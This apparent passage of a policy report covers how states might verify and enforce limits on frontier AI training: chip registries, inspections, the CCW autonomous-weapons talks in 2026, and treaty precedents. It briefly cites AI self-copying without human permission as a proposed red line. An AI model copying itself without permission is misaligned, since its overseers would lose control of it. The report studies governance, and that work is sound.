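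A treaty can avoid part of this problem by limiting the size of training runs, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would then not have to decide whether a model was civilian or military. The NPT does something similar by banning non-nuclear-weapon states from acquiring any nuclear explosive, even for peaceful uses such as digging canals. But the limit would also have to cover military data centres, which governments would be least willing to open to inspectors.

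The more closely inspectors examine AI development, the more they could expose:

| Check | What it could reveal about compliance | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A large undeclared data centre | Little that rivals cannot already see |
| Counting chips | Chips missing from the records | The state's total computing capacity |
| Measuring power use and network traffic | Training on a large scale | When major projects start and finish |
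| Reading training records | Whether a run exceeded the limit | The model's design, data and training methods |
| Testing the model itself | Dangerous capabilities | The model's strengths and weaknesses, or the model itself if someone copies it |

Technology can sometimes ease the trade-off. When OPCW inspectors analyse samples at a chemical plant, they can set their instruments to report only chemicals covered by the convention, which protects the company's trade secrets. An AI equivalent would report only whether a training run stayed within the limit. But both sides would have to trust the instrument, and each would suspect one that the other had built. Jeffrey Ding's study of US cooperation on nuclear safety, reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required much more trust, because each side risked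 revealing sensitive information.

### What inspectors could count

Critics in the literature Hatz reviews object to comparing AI with nuclear technology because AI is general-purpose, largely digital and developed by private companies. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two differ, because it can show in advance which nuclear methods will fail for AI. The comparison fits AI hardware much better than AI software.

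Chips are the best candidate for a declaration. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each controlled item in the nuclear supply chain has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A registry could track each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction, as nuclear accounting tracks fuel. Because chips are separate items, inspectors could count them and would avoid the measurement errors that occur when a plant processes plutonium in solution.

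Small gaps in a chip registry could matter. If owners could not account for 1% of 10 million registered chips, the missing 100,000 would be enough for a very large training run. Because chips break, an owner could report working chips as scrapped unless inspectors saw the remains. Chips also give off no radiation that would reveal them at a border. The first declaration would be the hardest to check because companies have already bought millions of chips without registering them.

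Data centres are harder to hide because large ones use a great deal of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect. From outside, however, a data centre that trains AI looks much like one that models the climate.

Counting training runs requires records from inside the data centre. Researchers have proposed a method in which the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training, along with a record of the data used. Inspectors then repeat the computation for some of the intervals and check whether the results match. If a developer divided a run into 1,000 intervals and falsified 5% of the records, rechecking 50 intervals at random would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one fake. This method shows only whether the records are accurate, so it cannot detect an unrecorded run on undeclared chips.

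Inspectors cannot count algorithms. An idea that halves the cost of training may fit on one page, and an engineer can take it to another company in their head. Model weights are nearly as hard to control. The largest models take up terabytes, so a security team may notice someone copying one. Afterwards, however, inspectors cannot use an inventory to find out how many copies exist, because copying a model leaves the original untouched, unlike taking plutonium, which reduces the stock.

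### A training run that takes a month

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a state secretly trains a model of that size on 100,000 chips. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly 40% of the theoretical maximum for Nvidia's H100. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 a second, so the run takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

This is almost exactly the IAEA's timeliness goal for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. An inspectorate that adopted the same goal might discover the run just as it finished. A state that knew the inspection dates could start the run the day after a visit.

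Unannounced visits would help detect banned runs. The table assumes that inspectors visit at random, on average once every 30 days, and recognise a banned run if they see one. It also assumes that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment.

| Chips | Length of run | Power needed | Chance of at least one visit during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 14 MW | Over 99% |
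| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 MW | 62% |
| 200,000 | 14 days | 280 MW | 38% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 1,400 MW | 9% |

A 62% chance of detection is too low for the pact between two states in the earlier example, which needed 75%. To reach that level, inspectors would have to visit each site about every three weeks. For 50 large sites, that is roughly 870 visits a year, which would cost about €50 million at the IAEA's average cost, so money is not the main obstacle.

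A small site is easier for a cheat to hide, but it has to stay hidden for most of a year. A huge site could finish a training run in days, but it would use as much electricity as a city, so it could not be hidden. Inspectors could not visit declared sites of that size often enough on any budget, so they would need the equivalent of seals and cameras, such as sensors that continuously record power use and network traffic. For small hidden sites, they would need the right to visit undeclared locations, something like the Additional Protocol.

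Better algorithms would gradually undermine the limit. If efficiency improves tenfold every two years, the rate Ho and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train in 2026 will take 10^24 in 2030. A developer could then train it in 29 days on 1,000 chips without breaking the limit. By 2032 it would need only 100 chips, which fit in one room.

Governments could lower the limit each time, but they would then have to inspect far more sites, including universities and ordinary businesses. Developers can also get around any limit on single training runs. They can train a large model in secret, use its answers to train a smaller one, and release only the smaller one. Or they can adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. A compute limit is therefore more useful for slowing the growth of the largest models than for preventing anyone from acquiring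 a known capability.

### Which methods are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI hardware. The table shows the ratings for the methods most relevant to inspection.

| Method | What it would show | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present and whether anyone has tampered with them | Usable now |
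| Monitoring power use | Where large data centres are operating | Usable now, but imprecise |
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip | Near term |
| Checking a chip's location by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near term |
| Counters built into chips | How much computing each chip has done | Needs research |
| Mathematical proof of how a model was trained | Whether a training record is honest | Needs research |
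| Chips that run only if several governments approve | Whether all parties agreed to a run | Speculative |

To check a chip's location, a server sends it a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply comes back within one thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 km of the server. A slower reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because networks can delay messages. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need only several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

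Secure counters are further off. The H100 already counts its own operations, but its designers added the counters to help engineers find faults, and an owner may be able to alter the readings. Leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure counters, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began now, secure counters might be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

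That could be too late. Ansari estimates that the few countries that now dominate advanced chip-making may lose their leverage between 2032 and 2036, as China builds its own industry and developers learn to train models on computers in different places. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections, though these were far smaller than frontier models.

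The counters would not have to be unbreakable as long as tampering left evidence, just as an IAEA seal shows when someone has opened a container. With the right laboratory, a government could probably alter a single chip undetected, but doing the same to 100,000 would be much harder. Ansari considers a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture a more serious threat, because it would affect every chip in a production run. This would worry China in particular as long as most of the best chips are American designs. In 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market.

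Two reports from 2025 suggest ways to verify agreements despite this distrust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches. One relies on features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A state that distrusted the chips could still rely on the devices or the people, and a state trying to cheat would have to defeat all six approaches. All of them need more development. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack and colleagues, concludes more optimistically that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology.

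These views conflict less than they seem to, because Ansari is most pessimistic about automatic methods that would work inside chips across many countries, whereas inspectors can already count chips and read meters. The ratings are also based on one author's reading of published work, not on tests or a survey of experts, and secret government research may be further ahead. But nobody has yet shown publicly that any combination of methods can catch a government determined to cheat.

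### What two states could check between themselves

The United States and China could do much of this without an international inspectorate. Both have satellites that can spot large data centres. They could exchange lists of their largest sites and visit a few of them each year, as Washington and Moscow did with missiles. From 1988 to 2001, US inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors outside a plant in Utah to check what left the gates. The later New START treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

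Bilateral verification suits the transparency problem in some ways. Each government knows who will see its secrets, and it can respond to a leak or an abuse by closing its sites to the other's inspectors. No third country gets information that could help it build dangerous systems. Both governments also have plenty of experts, so an international staff would add little technical help.

The arrangement would work less well outside the United States and China. American and Chinese companies can rent or build data centres in other countries, whose governments may not want inspectors from either power. As with incident warnings, one central body would be simpler than a separate arrangement between every pair of countries.

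Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a registry would be far more reliable if inspectors could count chips as they left its factories. But Taiwan would be very unlikely to admit Chinese officials, and Beijing would object to any agreement that treated Taiwan as a state. An international agency might be able to carry out the inspections instead. The IAEA already has a safeguards agreement in force for Taiwan, which it lists separately from its 191 states.

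An international inspectorate is also more useful than national inspectors when the two sides disagree about the findings. If US inspectors accused China of a secret training run, many governments would suspect a political motive. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear weapons programme, and that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases in Niger were forgeries. The IAEA was right. The United States invaded anyway, but other governments had an independent finding to compare with US claims.

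States can also combine the two approaches. Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, set up a joint agency in 1991 through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. The IAEA also inspects both countries and draws its own conclusions. The statute of the IAEA (2026) lets it apply safeguards to "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" if the parties ask. The founders of an AI agency could include a similar clause, so that two rivals could agree on a limit and ask the agency to check it.

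The United States and China could first try both approaches at less sensitive sites, by each opening an older data centre, with chips that no longer matter much, to visiting inspectors for practice. The hosts could hide 1,000 of 20,000 chips, or falsify part of a training record, and see whether the inspectors noticed. If the inspectors kept missing the hidden chips in a building they were free to search, the two governments would know that the method was not ready for a treaty.

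## Agreeing on binding limits

Inspectors can only check a limit that states have agreed on, and no treaty yet limits how capable an AI system anyone may build. To adopt one, states would have to take five steps:

1. Agree on the danger: enough governments must believe that going ahead could seriously harm them.
2. Define what the limit covers: the treaty needs a test that separates a forbidden weapon, chemical or training run from a permitted one.
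3. Settle who bears the cost: states that give up more than others will want money, time or some other concession.
4. Choose a decision rule: the rule determines how many objections can stop a text.
5. Bring in the states that matter: the limit has to bind those that could otherwise build the forbidden thing.

The steps affect each other. A government that expects to lose the most from a limit may dispute the danger, and majority voting may drive away the states whose participation matters. The closest test of this for AI is the talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2013.

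### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

An autonomous weapon uses sensor data to choose a target and attacks it without a person approving the strike. For example, a drone might search a district for tanks and hit the first one it recognises. States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs.

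Most of the rules of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) are in separate protocols, each binding only the states that accept it. The parties decide by consensus, as Khaama Press points out, yet in 1995 they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle. But few armed forces saw much value in blinding lasers, whereas the leading military powers are all developing autonomous weapons.

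The parties to the CCW set up a formal group of government experts on autonomous weapons in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the CCW's 2021 review conference, supporters of a treaty tried to open negotiations. The Japan Times' *Japan and U.S. block advancement in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons* (2021) lists Japan, the United States, Australia, South Korea, India, Russia and Israel as opponents. China said it could accept binding rules if states first agreed on definitions. The conference told the experts to keep talking but gave them no concrete goal.

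In 2023 the parties gave the group the clearer task of drafting "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, but left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker. The experts then met formally for ten days a year, or six working weeks over three years. Diplomats consult their governments between meetings, and informal talks continued throughout, but so little formal meeting time also suits governments that are in no hurry to reach an agreement.

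### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week. The automatic transcript in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records him describing five main elements:

- a description of the weapons that the text covers
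- a confirmation that the existing laws of war apply to them
- a requirement for control and human judgement, so that their use complies with those laws
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its likely effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability

The definition of an autonomous weapon had held up the talks for years. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Some delegations wanted the definition to depend on what a weapon's designers intended. The group rejected this, and the chair explained just before the report's adoption that what mattered was what a system can do (United Nations transcript). Otherwise, a manufacturer could have escaped the rules by claiming that an autonomous drone carrying explosives was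 designed for surveillance.

The definition also depends on who picks the target. Under the chair's explanation, it would appear to exclude a missile that officers fire at a particular column of tanks, because people have chosen that group of targets. It would cover a drone programmed to attack any tank it finds, because the drone selects which ones to hit.

Reaching consensus required concessions. Austria complained that the text had lost important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Switzerland and Panama also regretted what the experts had left out. Turkey accepted the report only on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations and that the word "must" merely restated duties each state already had. Turkey also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty, although Austria wanted it to. Both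 countries could support the report because it did not settle that question.

### A large majority and a blocked mandate

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, passed a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, with 163 votes in favour. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, but not China, as the five states that voted against it.

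Only the parties to the CCW can open negotiations under it, and only by consensus, so the resolution could not do so. The parties met in Geneva from 16 November for their next review conference. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. By the conference, about 100 countries supported binding rules. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, and campaigners wanted states to complete them within a year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

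At the preparatory meeting, the United States praised the experts' text and said that developing an instrument would almost certainly take several years, more meetings and specialised subgroups. It wanted the experts to spend that time working out how existing law applies and voluntarily exchanging national practices. Russia resisted more strongly and saw no convincing reason for any new restriction. It argued that autonomous weapons could have humanitarian advantages and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control.

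The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wanted more limits than the experts had agreed on. Its working paper (ICRC, 2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature. Under such a rule, a weapon could attack a tank on its own but not a civilian truck that might be carrying soldiers. The Red Cross also wants to ban systems whose effects users cannot predict.

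The conference overran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The parties gave the experts until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, possibly as a new CCW protocol, but gave them no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

### How much progress was it?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could judge it favourably or unfavourably. She stressed that states could still agree on a binding instrument (Anews). The foreign ministry of Switzerland, which chaired the conference, also welcomed the result, but Swiss press coverage was much less favourable (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*,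 2026), and the Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity.

The UN's reading has some merit. In 2021 the experts had no agreed definition, no text and no deadline for producing an instrument, and they now have all three. China's stated condition for accepting binding rules, agreement on definitions, has been at least partly met.

However, the campaigners' reading is more accurate if the aim is a binding limit. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed treaty negotiations in 2021 and again in 2026, and any one of them can block a protocol in 2028. Even if none does, a new protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it. The last two entirely new CCW protocols each took effect almost three years after they were adopted. At the same pace, a protocol adopted in late 2028 would take effect in late 2031, 18 years after the talks began.

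One reason for a state to block a treaty, rather than simply decline to join it, is that a treaty can make a weapon disreputable even for states outside it. India, which wants the experts to keep deliberating, told the preparatory meeting that states should avoid stigmatising new technologies.

### Leaving the consensus forum

Supporters of a treaty could take the talks elsewhere, as other campaigns have done. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed only to tighten the rules on landmines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban, which 122 states signed the following year. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3.

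A treaty on autonomous weapons might well pass in the same way, since 163 states have already voted for negotiations. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, and five European members (Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania) recently left it because they feared a Russian attack. A majority can adopt a treaty without the leading military powers, but members may find it hard to comply when a neighbouring rival hasn't joined. South Africa supports negotiations but warned against moving them outside the CCW, because the CCW's members have very different military capabilities.

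These talks are better evidence about consensus forums than about frontier AI. Dozens of countries can build a drone that finds its own targets, and several of the states that oppose a treaty are at war or preparing for one. At first, far fewer countries could break a limit on frontier AI, so a small group of governments might agree on one without a 128-member forum.

### Why states could phase out ozone-depleting chemicals

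The Montreal Protocol is probably the most successful binding limit that states have placed on an industry. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply each spring. Two years later, 24 states and the European Community signed the protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by 1999. The parties later agreed to phase them out completely, and every UN member has now joined.

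Several conditions made this possible. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Substitutes were available for some uses, and companies expected to develop others within a few years. A manufacturer that stopped selling CFCs could therefore sell substitutes instead, often at a higher price.

The treaty also discouraged countries from staying out, because members stopped buying CFCs from non-members and later stopped selling to them. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. China and India still refused to join until the parties agreed in 1990 to pay for the switch away from CFCs through a new fund. The fund started with $160 million for three years, and donors promised up to $80 million more if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

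The Montreal Protocol has a decision rule that suits a changing technology. A two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, if it includes a majority of both the richer and the poorer parties. The new schedule binds every party without ratification, including those that voted against it. In practice the parties have reached consensus on these changes, but a government that knows it could lose a vote has less reason to hold out.

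However, the problem was also easier than most. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the 1987 cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The agency expected benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, would therefore have gained from cutting them unilaterally, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

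### How five navies stopped building battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is closer to AI in one respect, because it restrained rivals in an arms race. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, some of them still under construction. Less than three months later, five powers signed limits on the total tonnage of their capital ships, the largest warships:

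| Power | Limit on capital ships |
|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 tons |
| Britain | 525,000 tons |
| Japan | 315,000 tons |
| France | 175,000 tons |
| Italy | 175,000 tons |

They also agreed to stop building new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

All five governments were short of money or facing voters who wanted to spend less on weapons. Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy. The treaty did not need inspectors because the ships were easy to count, too big to hide and took about three years to build, which would have given the other powers time to respond if one had cheated.

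Even so, the ratio between the fleets was hard to settle. Japan wanted a fleet with 70% of the American tonnage but accepted 60% in return for a promise by the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications on many of their islands in the western Pacific. American codebreakers had also read Tokyo's instructions to its negotiators, so the US delegation knew that Japan would accept 60%.

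The treaty did not cap the number of cruisers, which are smaller warships, and the powers soon competed to build those instead. They agreed to limit cruisers only in 1930, without France and Italy. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. An AI treaty that limited only training compute might similarly lead developers to invest in better algorithms, or in models that use more compute to answer each question.

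### Which of these conditions does frontier AI meet?

| Condition | CFCs in 1987 | Battleships in 1922 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes, five main navies | Yes, but falling costs will add more |
| Agreement on the danger | Strong and growing | Not needed, since cost was the motive | Partial |
| Acceptable substitutes | Yes, or expected soon | Existing ships stayed in service | Partial: developers could keep selling existing models |
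| Something easy to count | Factory output and trade | Ships | Chips, but not algorithms or copies of a model |
| Cheating takes years | Sometimes | Yes | No, a training run can take weeks |
| Shared pressure to save money | No, but compliance was cheap | Yes | Weak, because investors pay most of the cost |
| Rewards for joining | Trade and a fund | Restraint by rivals | Possible, through access to chips |

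Frontier AI clearly meets only one of the seven conditions, and it will meet that one less well as costs fall. The cost pressure could grow if investors lost confidence in AI or if governments had to finance the largest data centres themselves, and governments would then find a shared limit more attractive.

States could create some of the missing conditions, such as rewards for joining, which depend largely on political decisions. For example, governments could set up a fund to give poorer states access to approved models if they accepted the limit. But a treaty cannot create conditions that depend on the technology, such as training runs that take three years.

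The drafters could also adapt the Montreal Protocol's entry-into-force clause to make sure that the right states took part. The protocol could take effect only when at least 11 parties, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. If the United States had 70% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and everyone else 15%, a two-thirds clause based on compute would let an AI treaty start without China. To require China's participation, the drafters would have to set the threshold above 85%, and the remaining countries could then also delay the treaty if they all stayed out. Naming the United States and China in the text would be simpler, but it would give each of them a veto, as in the nuclear test-ban treaty.

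### Four proposals to limit or slow frontier AI

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures signed a Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, such as controlling nuclear weapons or copying itself without human permission. Red lines are attractive because rivals can share an interest in them. But a line such as "no dangerous self-copying" gives an inspector little to measure, so the signatories left most of the work of defining the limits to negotiators.

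The November 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, is much more specific. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Members would also have to move all but the smallest groups of advanced AI chips into monitored data centres. Belfield gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the limit is one twentieth of the compute used to train that model. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because better algorithms would weaken the limit. This closes a gap like the one the 1922 naval treaty left for cruisers, but such research is far harder to find than a data centre. MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

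Belfield's own proposal, the Secure Chips Agreement, would let a country import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. It would start with a registry that gave each chip a unique number, then add random audits and, later, security features inside the chips. Like the Montreal Protocol, the agreement would use trade to make joining worthwhile, and it could build on existing export controls. But as with the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, the threat of losing chips would put little pressure on the United States. Belfield thinks such institutions may take years or decades to build. He also accepts that the case for them would weaken if developers needed less compute or could spread a training run across many sites.

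The 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" concerns the speed of development. A treaty could address this by capping how fast the largest training run may grow. Belfield cites an estimate that training runs could grow 10,000-fold from GPT-4 to 2030, or nearly fourfold a year. Suppose a treaty allowed them only to double each year, while better algorithms continued to make training ten times as efficient every two years.

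| | Growth in training compute after three years | Growth including better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty, fourfold a year | 64 times | About 2,000 times |
| Treaty, twofold a year | 8 times | About 250 times |

Under the treaty, developers would reach the 2,000-fold level about 13 months later, after a little over four years instead of three. The delay might be worthwhile if researchers used it to improve safety testing, and governments might accept a slower pace more readily than a ban. But unless the treaty also limited algorithmic progress, it would slow development much less than one would expect from its headline cap.

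### What Washington and Beijing have said about limits

Neither government has endorsed any of the four proposals. The table lists each one with the closest thing either government said or did in autumn 2026.

| Proposal | What it needs from the United States and China | Closest position, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | A joint list of forbidden uses and behaviours | A shared view that humans should take part in military decisions |
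| MIRI's draft treaty | An end to frontier training and open data centres | No support from either government |
| Belfield's chips agreement | US chip sales on agreed terms, and Chinese acceptance of certification | New US restrictions on China's access to chips, and Chinese objections |
| A slower pace | A growth limit that both accept | Trump's emphasis on keeping the US lead |

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described an understanding on military decisions that comes closest to a limit, but VOA reports that it appeared in no written statement. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House published a commitment by President Joe Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions, but other governments have only Bessent's account of it.

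Its wording matters because armies already use AI for many tasks short of firing a weapon. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them make decisions faster than an enemy. He supports the principle but fears that commanders under pressure will rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions people must make. For example, an officer who approves 200 targets an hour on a computer's advice would be involved in every decision but have only 18 seconds for each. Liao also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war, so even the first step, agreeing on the danger, is incomplete.

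Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the United States helped block treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons in Geneva. A government can believe that humans should stay in control and still refuse to let a treaty define what that means. Trump opposes global rules but has said that AI has "some bad elements" that need watching.

China has been less openly opposed to binding rules. At the preparatory meeting, it supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW, but only under a mandate that every party could accept. This position carried little risk because China knew that the United States and Russia were likely to refuse negotiations anyway. China's response to a US offer to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing would show more about its intentions. When the presidents meet in Miami in December, they could issue the same sentence in both languages, naming at least one military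 decision, such as choosing a human target, that a machine may not make alone.

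## Enforcing limits against states and companies

Even if the United States and China signed a limit on frontier AI, someone would have to respond if either country broke it. Most treaties don't provide for this. Of the 53 treaties covered by a statistical review of treaty effects, only 11 include an enforcement mechanism, meaning that a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific penalty.

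### Do treaties with penalties work better?

The review is Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. The team searched 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties statistically, according to the lead researcher's summary for Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine. CTV News reported how many of the treaties had enforcement mechanisms:

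| Field | Treaties | With an enforcement mechanism | Measurable intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No |

Poirier and Hoffman, two members of the team, summarised the results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. They report that outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to make treaties more effective. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This suggests that an AI treaty with inspectors but no penalties might have little effect.

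The evidence for this is thin, though. Only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had an enforcement mechanism, and both were environmental. The review therefore includes no security treaty with penalties, the kind of treaty that a limit on frontier AI would most resemble. Researchers can also fail to find an effect because they have too little data.

Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without a penalty clause. One likely reason is that when a country breaks a trade agreement, a government that loses sales as a result can close its own market in return, even if the agreement has no such clause.

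Treaties negotiated through the OECD or the World Trade Organization (WTO) also had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that large forums weaken a treaty's text as they accommodate more countries. But the OECD and WTO deal largely with economic matters, so it is hard to tell whether the smaller forum or the subject explains the difference.

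### High compliance with shallow promises

Scholars of international law had been more optimistic in the early 1990s. Several, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, found that states keep most of their agreements without the threat of punishment. They blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administration or sudden economic change, and recommended technical help and transparency over sanctions.

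Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states may comply because they promise so little. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes because it has switched to easier music. A treaty's effect depends on its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. If an AI treaty capped training runs at 10^28 FLOP when nobody planned to exceed 10^27, every state would comply without changing its plans.

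A model of a tariff agreement shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two states each charge a 100% tariff unless they agree to cut it. If one breaks the agreement, the other suspends it for a time. As the promised cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the suspension has to last longer. A 5% cut needs a suspension of only two periods, but even a permanent suspension can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern would also apply to a limit on AI if each side were tempted to exceed it.

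The Washington Naval Treaty shows that detecting violations also does little good unless other parties respond. Warships were easy to count but harder to weigh, and Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20% heavier than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics held it back from responding to those that officials knew of or suspected.

The regulation of oil tankers is a better precedent. From 1954 to 1978, states limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were 3 to 30 times the legal limit. States then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships without the right certificate. Detention cost an owner about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could see a tank in port much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, and port officials could act without an international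 vote. By the same logic, governments might find it easier to require approved monitoring equipment in data centres than to police each training run, provided that someone could shut down data centres that lacked it.

Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. They put more weight on enforcement partly because governments know how to use it, whereas nobody knows how to change a rival's preferences on purpose.

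### What selection effects leave uncertain

States choose which treaties to join, so comparing members with non-members can be a misleading way to measure a treaty's effect. A government that already wants to do what the treaty requires is more likely to sign, and its behavior will then look like obedience to the treaty.

Correcting for states' hidden reasons for signing a treaty can greatly change the estimate of its effect. One example is an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule under which states give up restrictions on payments for trade and other current transactions. An early study by Beth Simmons found that accepting the rule made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) made this correction, estimated the effect at 13 points, and concluded that the commitment had little power of its own.

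In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that most of the difference came from other changes to the statistical model. When they ran von Stein's model with and without the correction, the estimate for states that had only just restricted payments fell from about 14 points to 10. They also argued that a treaty can attract willing states and still hold them to their word when circumstances later tempt them to break it.

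A good compliance record would therefore not prove that a limit on AI worked. Observers would need evidence of what a state gave up, such as a data centre it did not build or a training run it announced and then cancelled.

### From a violation to a UN penalty

In the nuclear field, the route to a UN penalty normally has five steps:

1. Finding: IAEA staff report what they know, and the agency's board of 35 states decides by majority whether a state has broken its obligations.
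2. Referral: the board reports the violation to the Security Council.
3. Demand: the Council usually tells the state to comply by a certain date.
4. Vote: sanctions need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.
5. Application: every UN member applies the sanctions through its own customs officers, banks and courts.

The fourth step protects the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France). UN rules require a state to abstain from some votes on disputes it is involved in, but not from votes on sanctions. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance with the judgment, and the United States vetoed the resolution. The General Assembly then passed a similar resolution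 by 94 votes to 3, but it had no practical effect.

### Iran and the reversed veto

Iran has no veto, so its case shows what the UN can do when the permanent members agree, and what happens when they stop agreeing.

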